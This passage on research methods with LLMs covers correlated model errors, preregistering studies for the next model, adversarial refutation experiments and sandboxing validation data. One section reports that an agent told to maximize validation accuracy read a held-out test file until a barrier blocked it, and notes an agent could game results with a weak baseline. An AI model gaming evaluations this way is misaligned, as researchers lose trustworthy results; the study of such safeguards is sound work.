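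*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement between runs predicted correctness in all twelve of its comparisons, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6, so a researcher who accepts every repeated answer will accept many wrong ones.

A different model is a better second reader, but its errors are less independent than they seem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more errors than weak ones, so choosing the two best models doesn't solve the problem.

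*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces error as much as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

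None of these tests used research plots, and models may share fewer errors on those. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows that agreement between independently trained models can be a good check on reasoning when their errors differ. The shuffled plots can show whether two models make different errors. If each model flags 8 of 100 shuffled plots and their errors are independent, both should flag the same plot less than once on average. If they both flag the same six, the second model's agreement adds little. A calculation is a better check than a second model, because a script doesn't make a vision model's mistakes.

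### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

In ordinary preregistration, researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. This offers little protection when a language model produces the data, for example by labeling texts, because the researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired result and then "preregister" that prompt. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the study on a model that isn't out yet when the plan is registered. The researcher settles the prompt and analysis on current models, registers them with a list of eligible model families, and then uses the first eligible model released afterward, so they can't tune the prompt to that model before registering.

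Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, on two tasks without a real effect. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, which presumably none were. A combination counted as producing a false effect if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. In the second, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, and the threshold for a false effect was choosing the second day at least 53% of the time.

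A false effect on one model didn't recur on the next in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own procedure, registering the study on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven false effects on the previous model didn't recur.

Much of this may be regression to the mean. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so many of the false effects in the diaries were probably noise. The published results support this. Of the 184 valid diary results, 44 (24%) passed the 53% mark. After a false effect, the next model passed it only slightly more often, in 12 of 44 cases (27%). For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of those prompts did seem to mislead successive models.

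The procedure is still useful because a researcher might pick a lucky result. But it can't remove a bias that old and new models share, and it leaves the data unchanged. If a pattern in the 144 plots is a fluke of the passages the researcher chose, the same fluke will be in the data given to the next model. The procedure therefore suits studies in which the model's answers are the measurements, but it doesn't replace fresh data.

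The wait is short, with a median of about ten days from a random starting date in the study period. Waiting without registering wouldn't help, because four of the six models released later still gave a false effect with at least one combination. A dishonest researcher could still register many plans and report only the one that works. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or publishing every plan after a delay.

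### Experiments designed to refute the claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that a claim produced with an agent's help should come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took time, but an agent can now make them with very little effort. The paper recommends treating an agent's output as a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it.

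Its example uses a US health survey. One agent was instructed to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no connection. For each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter of blood, the first agent estimated a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95% interval from −0.068 to −0.023). The second estimated a score 0.005 points higher (from −0.050 to +0.060).

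The second interval includes the first estimate, so the two results are compatible, although the paper presents them as conflicting. The second agent had chosen an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. A good attempt at refutation would have included a check that the analysis could find the effect if it existed, which can be done with planted patterns.

The paper describes POPPER, an agent system that already automates a limited form of refutation. It derives a series of tests from a hypothesis and combines their results while controlling the rate of false positives. In a comparison, it performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates and took a fraction of the time. But POPPER only analyzes existing databases. According to the paper, further analysis of old data can't replace an intervention, because a factor that nobody recorded could explain every result.

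This standard is hard to meet in fields such as astronomy or history, where researchers can rarely intervene. It is much easier to meet with neural networks, since anyone with the weights can run a new experiment in seconds. Suppose an attention head seems to attend to the previous token, but might instead attend to the start of the current word. The two explanations agree on words of two tokens. They predict different lines on the third token of a longer word, so one passage full of long words could refute either.

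The request should name the rival explanation and state what the claim and the rival explanation each predict. Simply asking an agent to attack a claim is risky. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the model readily dismissed a real effect when they asked for brutal criticism.

### Keeping the validation data out of reach

Once an agent has used data to develop a claim, the same data can't serve as a fresh test of it. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, prevents this by running the agent's code in an environment without the validation file. A separate program later tests the finished result on that file.

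To test the barrier, Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write about 50 programs for each of several conditions and always told it where the file was. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read the file without the barrier, and none could read it with the barrier in place. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to read the file, with or without the barrier. The experiment therefore shows that the barrier works, but not that agents commonly cheat without being told to.

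A barrier around a file can't keep out data that the agent can get elsewhere, such as a public dataset included in a software library. For the attention heads, the researcher has to withhold the new passages as well as the new plots, because GPT-2 is public and an agent that has the passages can compute the plots itself. Sargsyan also notes that an agent could make its result look good by comparing it with a deliberately weak alternative. The barrier was tested as a separate component and was not yet part of the full research system.

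That system also counts the agent's tests. Each test uses up part of an error budget, and each discovery restores some of it. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true, testing each at the 0.05 level found about 128 of the true ones and produced 90 false findings. Testing with the budget typically produced no more than one false finding, but it found only 58 of the true ones. A researcher who can easily follow up on every lead may prefer to test without the budget.

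A faulty test can give misleading p-values even when every comparison is accounted for. In one of Sargsyan's examples, three supposed improvements to a classifier had p-values below 0.0001 because the test treated overlapping samples as independent. A valid test on separate data gave p-values of 0.125, 0.25 and 1.

### Quick exploration and published claims

Simple checks are enough for a quick exploration, where the results are only leads and some will be wrong. The researcher asks a neutral question, hides the labels at first, and calculates anything that has a formula. Adding ten shuffled plots and a few planted lines takes a few minutes once the plotting script exists. Ten shuffled plots are enough to catch a model that flags half of everything, but too few to show that a model is reliable. Even if it flags none of them, its false-positive rate could be as high as 26%.

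A published claim needs a dated rule, at least 100 null plots if the evidence depends on a model's reading, and planted patterns as faint as the weakest effect discussed in the paper. The final test should use data that neither the researcher nor the agent has seen. If an agent did the search, it should have no access to those data, and the researcher should report how many patterns it tried. A causal claim also needs an intervention.

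Registering an analysis in advance and waiting to run it on the next model is worthwhile when a study uses a model's labels as its measurements. It would add little to a paper about previous-token heads, because the final evidence comes from a calculation that anyone can rerun.
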